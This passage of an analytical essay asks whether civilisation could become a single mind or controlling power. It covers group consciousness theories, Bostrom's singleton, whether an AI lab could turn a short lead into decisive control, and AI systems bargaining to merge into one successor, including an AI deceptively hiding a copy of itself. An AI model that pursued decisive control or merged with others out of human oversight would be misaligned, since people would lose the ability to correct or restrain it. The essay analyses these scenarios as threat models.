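Another objection uses the example of Leo, who manages the video feeds from part of an ocean trench for a conscious group. On Monday he doesn't know that the group exists. On Tuesday he finds out and carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed, and keeps working only because he doesn't want the group to stop seeing the trench. His thoughts about the group are now necessary for his work, so by Kammerer's principle the group stops seeing the trench. On Thursday he cheers up, and by the same principle the group sees it again. But the feeds and the group's behaviour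 are the same all week. Kammerer could interpret "necessary" more strictly, but then hardly any group would meet the conditions.

The remaining objection is that explaining an action through the group can be simpler than explaining it through the members. For example, an army might land on a particular beach because it offers the clearest route to the capital. Explaining the landing through every soldier's motives would be much more complicated. And if we must always explain things through their smallest parts, we might also have to explain people through their cells and leave out their minds.

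Although the case of Leo shows that Kammerer's wording needs revising, it still seems sensible not to assume an extra mind when the minds we already know about explain everything. But general AI could weaken this reply. If AI systems that had no experiences took over most of the planning and governing, the civilisation would no longer depend on parts that consciously thought about it. Kammerer's principle would then no longer rule out a mind of the whole, though it wouldn't give us a reason to believe in one.

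### What theories of consciousness imply for a planetary network

According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, a brain has many specialised processors working side by side, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small central workspace that makes it available to all of them. A planetary network would therefore need to select a small amount of information at a time and broadcast it to all its parts. The internet fits poorly because it carries billions of messages at once and none reaches every part. A network of AI systems would fit much better if it sent a few selected items at a time to every power grid, hospital and laboratory, and they all adjusted their plans in response.

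List accepts that a group could have a global workspace, but global workspace theory may explain only awareness. Chalmers has objected that it doesn't explain why information in the workspace should come with any experience. The message board that OpenAI's agents shared in July 2026 was arguably a crude workspace, and few people would conclude that the group felt anything.

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, tries to explain experience directly. It holds that a system is conscious to the degree that its parts depend on one another, and measures this by a quantity called Φ (phi). In the simplified version that List uses, you calculate it like this:

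1. Divide the system into two parts, A and B.
2. Keep A's present state fixed, set B at random, and measure how uncertain A's next state becomes.
3. Do the same with A and B exchanged, and add the two results.
4. Repeat this for every possible division, and find the one with the least dependence for the size of its smaller part. Its total is Φ.

Two switches that each copy the other's position have a Φ of 2. If you set one at random, the other's next position is equally likely to be on or off, which counts as one bit of uncertainty, and the same is true the other way round. If neither switch affects the other, Φ is 0. A ring of a million switches, each copying its left-hand neighbour, also has a Φ of 2, because dividing the ring into two halves breaks only two links. A very large network can therefore be connected throughout and still have a small Φ.

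Some evidence supports the theory. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but seems to contribute nothing to consciousness. The theory can explain this if the cortex is much better integrated. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that a system could have a very high Φ while doing nothing but mechanical arithmetic. If he is right, a high Φ is not enough for consciousness, though it might still be necessary.

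List argues that Φ would be low in a typical group agent, far below its value in a mouse's brain, for three reasons. Firms and states divide into mostly self-contained departments. If half a board of directors started voting at random, the other half would carry on fairly sensibly. And most of the thinking happens inside people's heads, while the links between them add much less.

Tononi's theory also includes an "exclusion postulate": when one integrated system lies inside another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. People's brains are almost certainly better integrated than the groups they belong to, so the groups would have no experience.

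The postulate implies that if a network that included people became more integrated than a human brain, the people in it would lose consciousness. Schwitzgebel imagines an election with so many voters and ballot questions that one more postal vote would push it past this threshold. That vote would end everybody's experience, although they would all go on talking and behaving as before. This seems a good reason to doubt the postulate, but List's argument from low Φ doesn't depend on it.

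List's argument is an estimate, because calculating Φ requires a complete wiring diagram, and Aaronson suspects that the calculation is impractical for large systems even with one. *What it might be like to be a group agent* replies that List is too quick, and that groups could in principle be integrated enough to be conscious, though their consciousness would probably be very different from their members'. List allows that a science-fiction group might have a higher Φ. The AI minds Beren describes, which exchange thoughts directly and share modules, could be such a group because they might not divide neatly into departments and individuals.

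So the two theories could imply opposite conclusions about the same civilisation. A world government that broadcast every important fact to loosely connected regions might count as conscious under global workspace theory but have almost no Φ.

### Why it matters whether the whole can feel

List's conditions for agency don't require experience, so if he is right, a civilisation could become one agent, with a single policy on everything, and still feel nothing. We would then be unable to tell from how it acts as one agent whether it had a mind in the fullest sense, one that has feelings.

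Whether the civilisation had experiences or was only an agent would affect how much it mattered in itself. List thinks that an oil company should be responsible for its spills but shouldn't have the same rights as a person, and that its rights have to be justified by what they do for people, and perhaps animals. The same would apply to a civilisation that was only an agent. It would be worth protecting for the sake of those who lived in it, and nobody could justify sacrificing them for its own good. If it had experiences, it might have interests of its own, and harming it could be wrong even if no person suffered. Anyone who claims that humanity is becoming something greater than its members, and that they should make sacrifices for it, therefore needs much more than evidence of agency.

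### A brain for the Earth

The economist Topher McDougal thinks the Earth might acquire a mind in the fullest sense. *Could a planet really develop a brain?* calls this the Gaiacephalos hypothesis and warns readers not to take it as a metaphor. The brain would consist of microchips, storage devices and fibre-optic cables, and would grow out of companies and governments that relied on AI. Nobody would design the whole brain. Its decisions would emerge from arguments and compromises among its parts, and people would end up subordinate to it.

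McDougal sees four precedents for a planetary brain, which would be the fifth step in the series after simple cells, complex cells, animals with brains, and centralised states. At each earlier step, successful units preyed on others until prey became scarce, then formed partnerships that grew into collectives. The collectives became hard to manage, and the ones that developed a central way of processing information did best.

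The precedents are much better evidence that coordination will increase than that consciousness will emerge. Of the four, only animals with brains clearly brought new experience into the world. Cells probably feel nothing, and Schwitzgebel and his critics disagree about whether states do. McDougal won't call the outcome "statistically probable", but he hopes the idea might act as a self-fulfilling prophecy and help people live sustainably. But a planetary network that stopped climate change would look the same from outside whether or not it felt anything.

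The science-fiction writer Brin (2025), in *Macro-Consciousness*, responds that the idea is older than McDougal seems to realise, and points to Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov. He says that a merged mind was especially popular in the 1950s and 1960s, when it looked like the only hope for a quarrelsome species with nuclear weapons. In his own novel *Earth*, he tries to show that a planet could have an overarching unity without suppressing individuals. A novel can make that idea easier to imagine, but it can't show that minds can overlap in this way, which Tononi's exclusion postulate rules out.

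Brin adds, not very seriously, that nobody has disproved his speculation about superconducting minerals deep inside the Earth. The wider idea is also weak because nobody could disprove it as stated. Neither Brin's post nor McDougal's article describes anything we would observe only if a planet were conscious.

### What people could observe now

Researchers could already test whether a civilisation has become one mind in the senses that don't involve experience. They could compare its results with those of its best single company, state or AI system to see whether it solves problems as a whole. They could also check whether it uses a model of itself by looking for cases in which its shared figures were wrong. If governments and AI systems everywhere relied on one estimate of the world's food stocks, and an error in it led them all to plant too little, the civilisation would be acting on a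 model of itself. Finally, they could trace how often one piece of news changes plans in every part of the civilisation.

Integration is harder to measure, but neuroscientists have a rough method for brains: they send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and record the response. The response is widespread and varied in an awake person, but it stays local or becomes the same everywhere when the person loses consciousness. Nobody can run this test on a whole civilisation, but accidents sometimes approximate it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The machines failed worldwide, but all in much the same way. If the comparison means anything, this looks more like the response of an unconscious brain than an awake one.

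The brain test works because researchers could check it on people who were able to say whether they had been conscious, but they have no civilisation they can check it on in the same way. A planetary AI system's claim to have feelings would be weak evidence, because the system would have learned to talk about feelings from human writing. Someone certain of integrated information theory could calculate an answer, given a complete wiring diagram and enough computing power, but no experiment available today could show whether that theory or any of its rivals is true of civilisations.

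## Judging whether general AI would bring one controlling power or many

People can often see who has power over whom. If two states dispute an island and the stronger one obeys a court that awards the island to the weaker, the court has some power over both. A civilisation has one controlling power if a single authority could settle every such dispute. General AI might produce an authority like that, or it might leave many powers that can't overrule one another.

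### What counts as a singleton

A singleton has one decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, lists two of the powers that this agency would have:

- preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside;
- controlling the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

The United Nations has neither power. It can't tax anyone, and any of five states can block action by its Security Council.

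Very different things could hold these powers:

| Form of singleton | What is at the top | Would the civilisation be one agent? |
|---|---|---|
| World democracy | An elected government | Perhaps, to the extent that a country is |
| World dictatorship | One person or party | The regime might be, but its subjects need not share its goals |
| Machine | A superintelligent AI, or a greatly enhanced copy of a human mind | The machine would be, but the people under it need not be part of it |
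| Shared values | Nobody in particular | Only if people also coordinated what they did |
| Self-enforcing moral code | Nobody in particular | Only if the code directed people towards common goals |

The last two forms have no ruler. Bostrom suggests that all advanced cultures might come to accept the same basic values, and he counts those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in a broad sense. But people can want the same thing and still fight, as Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V did for decades over Milan. To prevent such conflicts, the shared values would have to be impartial, so that no one would care who held Milan.

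A moral code could enforce itself if it required its followers to treat one another better than outsiders. Suppose a follower gives up 3 units of benefit a year, and good treatment from everybody is worth 10. If a fifth of the world follows the code, a new follower gains 2 and gives up 3, so the code dies out. If two-fifths follow it, a new follower gains 4, which exceeds the loss, so the code spreads to everyone. The tipping point is 30 per cent. Followers also need some way to tell one another from cheats. If people deal mostly with their neighbours, two rival codes could each hold half the world indefinitely.

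### Whether a world with a singleton is one entity

Bostrom stresses that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. If the singleton were a superintelligent machine, it might only guarantee security, so discreetly that people hardly ever noticed it.

Suppose a machine stops anyone from making engineered plagues and could stop anything else, but doesn't. Two hundred countries still tax their citizens, dispute fishing rights and found religions. This world has a singleton, and the machine is clearly one entity, but the civilisation isn't, because one power can control many separate entities.

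So a singleton would confirm the unity claim in only one of its four senses. The term is also so broad that even if we knew a singleton would form by 2200, we wouldn't know whether people would vote, obey a tyrant or agree with one another. But it does exclude the present world, in which several states have nuclear weapons and nobody can overrule them. Every kind of singleton could also solve problems that need the whole world to act together, and Bostrom wanted a single word for that ability.

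### The trend towards larger political units

The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom thinks this is more likely true than not, partly because a long historical trend towards larger social groupings would lead to a singleton if it continued. People once lived in bands of hunter-gatherers, later in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now they also have multinational organisations and regional alliances.

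If the number of independent political units kept falling at its past rate, it would reach one in about 2,300 years. This estimate assumes the world had 200,000 units three thousand years ago, which is only a guess, and has about 200 now. The number would then have halved about ten times, or once every 300 years, and going from 200 to one would take nearly eight more halvings. AI could speed this up, but the forecast would then depend on what AI did rather than on the trend.

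The number of states has also risen. The United Nations began with 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, mostly because empires broke up. Bostrom is talking about higher levels of organisation, and the new states have joined many of those, so the increase doesn't refute him. But these higher levels don't have the powers of a singleton. Britain, for example, left the European Union in 2020 without anyone using military force to stop it.

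More fundamentally, the trend may depend on rivalry. Towns and tribes often joined together because a stronger neighbour threatened them, or because one of them conquered the rest. If only three blocs remained, each might deter the others with nuclear weapons, and there would be no outsider left for them to unite against. The trend could then easily stop at two or three blocs.

### The need to solve global problems

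A singleton could prevent arms races and a race to settle space that would waste most of the resources found there. It could also stop one group from using a new technology to seize everything, and steer evolution away from outcomes that nobody wants. Bostrom thinks support for a singleton could grow as these problems became more pressing, especially after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations, for example, were both founded after world wars.

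This is a good argument that a singleton would be useful, but that doesn't mean one would form. Creating a singleton is a global coordination problem, because every state would prefer the others to give up their armies first. The United Nations is also a discouraging precedent, because its strongest founding states insisted on a veto even though they had just been through the worst war in history.

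States can also solve some of these problems without a singleton, as they did when they agreed to protect the ozone layer. Arms races are harder, since a state may gain far more by cheating on an arms treaty than by cheating on the ozone treaty. Better monitoring might be enough to make some arms treaties work, but probably not those covering weapons that a small team could build in a basement.

Bostrom himself gives several sensible reasons to resist a singleton. When one state adopts a ruinous policy today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to somewhere better. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton, because nowhere would be outside its control. He accepts that "enlightened resistance" might make a singleton less likely if the costs and risks outweighed the benefits. Surveillance and reliable lie detection would make central control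 easier, while cryptography could make it harder.

### Whether anyone could get far enough ahead

The reason for expecting one controlling power that depends most on AI is that a company or state could gain a decisive lead. It could make a breakthrough, become much more powerful than everybody else, and use its advantage to stop the others from catching up. This could happen without a wider trend towards unification or an agreement to unite.

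The usual objection is that nobody stays ahead in AI for long. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the group's Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models held first place, typically for about seven weeks each. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

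Companies stay ahead for longer than models do, because a company's new model often overtakes its own previous one. OpenAI, for example, led for 194 days in a row, first with o1-mini for 96 days and then with o1. Globaia, which charts the same index, counts 12 changes of the leading company since GPT-4, so each lead lasted a little over three months on average.

Some of these changes may not be real. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI had put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. A few weeks later, Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 Pro back in front by 0.3 points, presumably because new test results had shifted the scores. Each model's score had a margin of error of several points. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a lead of 0.3 points equals about a week of progress. Other indexes can give a different order. In the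 autumn of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models reached only second place in the rankings of Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the gap between open and closed models shows how long a leader has an ability before everyone can get it. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026, up from an average of three months in an earlier study. That estimate counts an open model as caught up when the older closed model is no longer clearly better. If the open model has to score higher, the gap is six months. The difference in scores averaged 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the current rate.

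The true gap between open and closed models is probably larger than public test scores indicate. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their makers work harder to improve scores on public ones. AI companies also don't always release their best models, so outsiders can't measure any lead that comes from unreleased ones.

### Why a short lead could become decisive

Even if all these figures are right, they don't show that leads will stay short or unimportant. The same lead in months can mean very different things at different rates of growth. Suppose a follower is always 60 days behind the leader on the same curve. If ability doubles every four months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable. If ability instead follows the growth equation with p = 2, which reaches a singularity at a definite date, the leader pulls away:

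| Days before the singularity | Leader's ability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 365 | 1.2 times |
| 30 | 3 times |
| 7 | 9.6 times |
| 1 | 61 times |

Nobody's ability will become infinite, and the follower is still only 60 days behind, but that might be enough for one power to take control if the leader could use the time to stop the follower. Progress has already sped up once. Epoch AI finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, so a two-month lead now represents almost twice as much ability as it used to.

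The number of months between the leader and its rivals could also grow. A company whose models did most of its research might stop selling the best ones, so that rivals could neither use them nor learn from them. It might spend its profits on chips that its rivals then couldn't buy. But its rivals would be automating their own research too, and people would still spread ideas by changing jobs and talking.

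A lead also has to last long enough for the leader to do something decisive with it. Breaking into a rival's computers might take days, whereas building enough factories or weapons to control a continent would take years unless AI made construction much faster. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, from 1945 to 1949. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused, and no singleton formed. The United States had few bombs, and using them to rule the world would have meant a terrible war that most Americans didn't want. A superintelligence might find easier and less bloody methods, so the precedent isn't conclusive. But it shows that a long lead in the most powerful technology of the day doesn't automatically bring control.

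How often the leading company changes is therefore weak evidence either way. It would be more worrying if the gap between the best company and the next best widened over several releases in a row, and if the leader kept its strongest models to itself. States also matter, because a government could take over its country's AI companies. In Epoch's mid-2026 scores, Qwen3.7-Max, one of the strongest Chinese models, was about 8 points, or roughly seven months, behind GPT-5.5 Pro.

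### Whether AI systems could merge

AI systems might also form a single power without any of them defeating the rest. The simplest way would be for them all to run on the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Copies of one model tend to reason alike, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. But two copies can represent opposite sides in a lawsuit and try hard to beat each other, so systems with the same weights can still have different goals.

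AI systems with different goals could bargain and agree on a common one. Suppose one AI's goal is to fill the solar system with telescopes and another's is to fill it with gardens. The telescope AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war between them, but the war would destroy 30 per cent of all resources. On average, war would leave the telescope AI with 42 per cent of the present resources and the garden AI with 28 per cent. Both would do better by agreeing to split the resources 60 to 40. To enforce the deal, they could build a new AI that valued both telescopes and gardens, hand everything over to it and shut themselves down.

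Human rulers can seldom do this, because neither side can see what the other intends or bind its own successors. AI systems might be able to read each other's code and weights, and to check the new system together before giving it any power. This would take far better methods than exist now, since nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its weights. An AI could also show its partner one copy of itself and hide another. The partners would still have to agree on a split, because both would do better than war with any share for the telescope AI between 42 and 72 per cent.

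People debating AI risk online have long disagreed about whether advanced AI systems would coordinate so well that they would in effect be a single agent. Those who doubt it argue that the ability to coordinate improves gradually, so people would see power becoming more concentrated and could respond before it went too far. They add that agents with different values usually do better through law and trade than through war, even when some are much stronger. Those who expect a single agent answer that a gradual process can still end in one. That seems right, but a gradual process would at least give people a warning.

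One way to tell a merged agent from a close alliance is to ask what would happen if somebody cut the connections between the parts. If one ally wanted telescopes and the other wanted gardens, each would go back to pursuing its own goal, whereas each part of a merged agent would keep pursuing both. Another way is to ask what would happen if one side grew stronger. An ally would demand a bigger share, but a merged agent would have no separate sides to make that demand. Unions between people are usually somewhere in between. Scotland, for example, held a vote in 2014 on whether to leave its union with England, three centuries after joining it.

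Cutting the connections between ten thousand identical copies that all want the same thing gives an odd answer, because they then look like ten thousand agents. It may not matter to outsiders whether they are called one agent or many, because an alliance that never broke up would be just as hard to resist as a single agent. Such an alliance could be a singleton if it was strong enough.

### The plural view

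Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), a group of researchers mostly at Google, expect the opposite of a merger. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they call the idea of one mind improving itself to godlike intelligence almost certainly wrong. They use "intelligence explosion" more loosely than Good did, for any large jump in what groups can work out together. In their account, primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let people build on what earlier generations knew, and writing and law let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding how those accounts kept the whole economy going.

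On this view, AI continues the series. Language models learn from what people have written to one another, so what they learn is largely social. Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to grow "like a city, not a single meta-mind", with billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents working together in shifting combinations. An agent with a hard problem might split into copies, give each copy part of the work, and combine the results.

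Companies now train models to behave well largely by having people rate their answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", which would rely on roles and rules instead. A courtroom works because everybody knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury should do, whoever fills those roles. Similarly, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring software for discrimination, and other AI systems would check the labour department's AI.

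The historical series supports this view less than it seems to. Evans and colleagues model it partly on the major transitions that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry described. In one of those, separate cells joined to form animals, so many parts can combine into a tightly unified body. Their other examples stayed plural, but that may be because people couldn't exchange thoughts directly or copy themselves, and AI systems can already copy themselves.

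The plural view also conflicts with the singleton less than it seems to. It denies that there will be one giant mind, but Bostrom's singleton can contain many minds, as long as one body has final authority over them. Evans and colleagues admire the American constitution for setting power against power, but it does so within a single state whose courts can settle most disputes. If AI institutions on a world scale had a final court that everyone had to obey, they would make up a democratic singleton. Without one, it's hard to see what would happen when the two strongest members disagreed.

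In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) gave an earlier version that goes further. They describe society as a superorganism but want it to hold a wide variety of people, machines and organisations, each with its own view of the world. Fluid coalitions would replace fixed governments, much as volunteers come together around open-source software. The scheme relies on abundance, so that nobody has to compete to survive. But abundance wouldn't end every conflict, because people with plenty to eat still fight over who makes the rules and over holy places such as Jerusalem, which can't be duplicated.

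### A debate inside one model

Evans and colleagues' main new evidence comes from experiments on individual AI models. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Evans and Agüera y Arcas also co-wrote that study, so the essay isn't independent support for it.

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in maths, science, logic and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models, including close relatives of both. Another AI model checked each chain of reasoning for four features of conversation: questions followed by answers, shifts of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and reconciliation. On the same problems, and allowing for the length of the text, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary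 relative's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain shifts of perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points. These features were rare in the reasoning of the ordinary models, whether small or very large.

The judge also estimated how many perspectives each text contained. It found five in one of DeepSeek-R1's attempts at a chemistry problem, including a sceptic who kept checking assumptions, and seven when the model rewrote a single sentence. The ordinary model's attempts at the same sort of task read like one generalist talking. To check the judge, Kim and colleagues had it read 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the real numbers (0.86).

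They then tried to cause the effect. In a much smaller model, they found an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model played a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, it could make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 of these puzzles, accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and the reasoning became more like a conversation. Strengthening other conversational features, chosen at random, raised accuracy by about four percentage points more than strengthening random features of other kinds.

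In another experiment, Kim and colleagues rewarded small models only for correct answers in the right format, yet the models began to question themselves and shift perspective. Models that had first practised on dialogues improved faster than those that had practised on monologues, particularly early in training.

This is fairly good evidence that arguing with itself can help a model reason. Evans and colleagues make the stronger claim that the conversational structure causally accounts for the reasoning models' advantage on hard problems. The clearest causal test used one arithmetic game and one small model. When Kim and colleagues turned the surprise feature down, the model's reasoning became less conversational, but its accuracy fell only to 23.8 per cent. So most of the model's normal accuracy on that game didn't seem to depend on the debate.

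Calling the voices a society is also partly a matter of interpretation. Kim and colleagues could check the judge's answers on human debates because the number of speakers was known, but a model's reasoning has no true number of voices to check against. A single author can also produce many voices, as when a playwright writes convincing arguments between seven characters.

Even if each model does contain a society, that is little evidence about whether a civilisation will have one controlling power. The voices in DeepSeek-R1 share one set of weights and produce a single final answer. They own nothing, can't leave, and have no interests outside the problem. Companies and states differ from them in nearly all these ways. The findings could just as well support the unity claim, since they suggest that one entity can contain many perspectives and work better as a result. A singleton that wanted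 to solve hard problems would have good reason to encourage disagreement among its parts, and Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent one might deliberately increase its internal diversity.

### General AI made of many agents

The plural view has better support from economics. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that general AI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general. For example, an agent writing a financial report might ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, then combine the results. The group could write the report even if no single agent could. General AI would then be a "state of affairs", more like an economy than a machine.

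Cost is the main reason to expect many AI agents rather than one. Suppose a top model costs a dollar a task, a specialist costs five cents, and specialists can handle nine tasks in ten. A system that sends each task to the cheapest agent able to do it would cost 14.5 cents a task on average, about a seventh of the cost of using only the top model. Standard ways for agents to communicate make such a system easier to build.

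Tomašev and colleagues also point to gaps in what single models can do, but this part of their argument has quickly become dated. They wrote that most models could manage only software tasks that take a person less than three hours, but that limit has been rising about tenfold a year. If one model can soon do nearly everything, cost will be the main remaining reason for a patchwork of models.

General AI might emerge as a patchwork of agents without anyone noticing, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. They also suggest watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of data, which might act as lasting "intelligence cores". The patchwork could form gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduced a better way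 of dividing work among the agents.

A patchwork of AI agents could lead to one controlling power or many. Some agents might form firms and become group agents, while others might trade with one another without sharing a goal. AI agents can exchange information much faster than people, and one coordinator could in principle deal with every agent directly, without layers of managers. If a single coordinator assigned most of the world's work, its owner would have enormous power, even if many different agents did the work.

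The remedy that Tomašev and colleagues propose raises the same problem. They want agents to trade in controlled markets, cut off from the open internet and from real financial systems, with rules, audits and reputation checks. Somebody has to write the rules and decide which agents may enter. If each country ran its own market, there would be many such authorities. But if one body ran a market that the whole world's economy depended on, it could ruin almost anyone by shutting them out. That body would be well on the way to having both powers that define a singleton, even if no AI system in the market was generally intelligent.

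## Calculating how far apart the parts of one entity can be

An organisation that ran the market for the world economy could shut out a trader anywhere on Earth in well under a second, but its order would take more than four years to reach a trader near the nearest star beyond the Sun. This delay is called light lag. It is the minimum time a signal needs to cross a distance, and no amount of intelligence can shorten it. Light lag restricts a single mind far more than it restricts a government or a shared set of rules.

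### How wide a mind can be

The parts of a system can think together only if signals cross the whole of it in less time than one step of thought takes. The greatest possible width is therefore

d = c × t

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, and t is the length of a step. If one part has to question another and get an answer within the step, the limit is half as large.

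Suppose a brain needs about 10 milliseconds to link its parts. Light covers 3,000 kilometres in that time, so a mind that worked at human speed could be almost as wide as the Moon. A mind a million times faster would have to fit into 3 metres.

The wider a mind is, the more slowly it has to think, because each step has to wait for a signal to cross the mind. At 10 milliseconds a step, one second of human thinking takes 100 steps.

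| Distance | Light lag | Time needed for one human second of thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Across a brain-sized computer (15 cm) | 0.5 nanoseconds | No slowing needed |
| Halfway round the Earth (20,000 km) | 0.07 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Earth to Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 5 to 37 hours |
| Sun to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star (4.25 light-years) | 4.25 years | 425 years |
| Across the Galaxy (100,000 light-years) | 100,000 years | 10 million years |

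If a mind had stretched from the Sun to Proxima Centauri since the Big Bang, it would have done about a year's worth of human thinking. A mind as wide as the Galaxy would have done 23 minutes' worth.

The rule's weak point is that "a step of thought" has no agreed length. A nerve cell takes about a millisecond to fire, which would limit a mind to 300 kilometres across. Neurons rarely fire more than about 100 times a second, which gives the 10 milliseconds used here and a limit of 3,000 kilometres. The mind as a whole takes 100 milliseconds or more to act, and *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) uses a step of about that length to reach a limit of 30,000 kilometres. The Earth fits inside only the last of these limits, so the rule doesn't settle whether a planet could have one mind that thinks at human speed. Beyond the Earth, the choice of step hardly matters,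 because even with steps of 100 milliseconds, a mind that reached Proxima Centauri would need about 42 years for one second of thinking.

### Sandberg's giant computers

Sandberg's study asks how large and powerful a computer could get under the known laws of physics. To compare systems of different sizes, he uses the ratio

S = length / (signal speed × time for one step)

When S is 1, a signal crosses the system in one step. The human brain has an S of about 1, given a length of 0.1 metres, nerve signals that travel at 100 metres a second and steps of a millisecond. Microprocessors in 1999 had an S of 0.01 or less, so the delay was negligible. Sandberg puts the internet at about 3, but assumes it is only 1,000 kilometres wide. For signals that travel halfway round the Earth, the same calculation gives nearly 70.

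He then sketches some extreme designs. One, which he calls Zeus, is a ball of almost solid diamond with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and nearly twice the mass of the Earth. Light takes 0.03 seconds to get from its centre to its surface, but its components switch in about a trillionth of a second, so S is about 40 billion. If we stretched each switch to 10 milliseconds, a signal from a distant part would take nearly 13 years to arrive. The largest piece of Zeus that could stay synchronised at full speed would be about a third of a millimetre across.

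Zeus would also consist almost entirely of wiring. If the radius doubles, the number of processors can rise eightfold, but the long connections between them also double in length, so together they take up sixteen times as much room. In Sandberg's design the processors form a layer only 1,350 metres thick, and their connections fill the interior.

Another design, Uranos, is a swarm of machines surrounding a star at the Earth's distance from the Sun. It has far more energy than Zeus, but a message between two of its parts takes 660 seconds on average. If the equivalent of one second of human thinking takes 100 such messages in a row, Uranos as a whole would need about 18 hours to do it.

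Heat makes the problem worse. A computer that cools passively loses heat only through its surface, so a bigger one has to produce less heat per cubic metre. In a later essay, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg considers hardware whose heat limits a computer's radius to 470 metres at full speed. At 3 per cent of full speed, it produces a thousandth of the heat per cubic metre, so the radius can grow to 470 kilometres. The computer becomes a thousand times wider, but the slower steps let each synchronised part grow only about 32 times wider. The larger computer therefore contains about 32,000 times as many parts that can't stay in step with one another. Pumping coolant through the interior helps, but the pipes take up space and lengthen the delays.

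Sandberg does not conclude from this that very large minds are impossible. The human brain as a whole is slow, but people react quickly because low-level systems produce most of their reactions, which the conscious mind afterwards attributes to itself. A larger mind might have many more layers. Small regions would think fast, coordination within groups of regions would be slower, and the top layer would be slower still but would experience the whole as acting in real time.

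This seems plausible for a planet, but less so for a mind spread between stars, because a message from its top layer would take eight and a half years to get a reply. Nearly everything we would recognise as thinking would happen inside the local minds, and an observer would have trouble telling the arrangement from a federation.

Sandberg also mentions wormholes, shortcuts through space that general relativity seems to allow. A network of them could keep a mind unified across any distance. Nobody knows whether wormholes can exist, so a forecast of interstellar unity that depends on them needs evidence that they can.

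### Faster minds live in a larger world

In *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay from around 2011, Jacob Cannell argues that AI will fragment civilisation because it thinks so fast. For a mind running a million times faster than ours, a year of thinking takes about thirty seconds. To such a mind, light seems to travel at 300 metres a second, roughly the speed of an airliner, so conversation is possible only within a building.

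Cannell divides the time a message takes by the time a neuron takes to fire. For early peoples, whose messengers might need months to cross a continent, the ratio was more than a billion. New words and beliefs appeared faster than they could spread, so languages and cultures split. Messages now cross the world in a fraction of a second, so the ratio is in the hundreds and cultures have probably begun to converge. For minds a million times faster, the ratio would be about 100 million, which Cannell compares to the Roman Empire or to America before the telegraph. For minds a billion times faster, it would approach 100 billion, higher than in prehistory. At that speed, he thinks, strong singletons, global governments and modern markets would be unlikely or impossible.

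The Roman comparison weakens his argument. If a message takes 0.2 seconds to cross the world, a mind running a million times faster than a human's would experience the delay as a little over two days. Roman officials in distant provinces waited weeks for letters from the capital, yet Rome governed those provinces for centuries while its subjects kept many languages and gods. So a civilisation of such minds on Earth could plausibly split into thousands of cultures and still have one controlling power.

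The argument is stronger for faster minds. With a billionfold speed-up, 0.2 seconds would seem to last more than six years. Light would travel 30 centimetres in a subjective second (Cannell gives ten times that, apparently by mistake), and a mind that kept the human ratio between its steps and its size would be about 3 millimetres wide. The argument is also stronger away from Earth. To minds a million times faster than ours, a message to Mars would seem to take between 6 and 42 years, which is longer than a message to Proxima Centauri would take for us.

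Readers replied that fast minds don't always have to run at full speed, and that an AI travelling to another star could slow its thinking until the trip seemed short. Sandberg's later essay makes a similar point about civilisations. The universe could seem to move at a convenient speed to a slow top layer, even if everything outside seemed frozen to the individuals below it.

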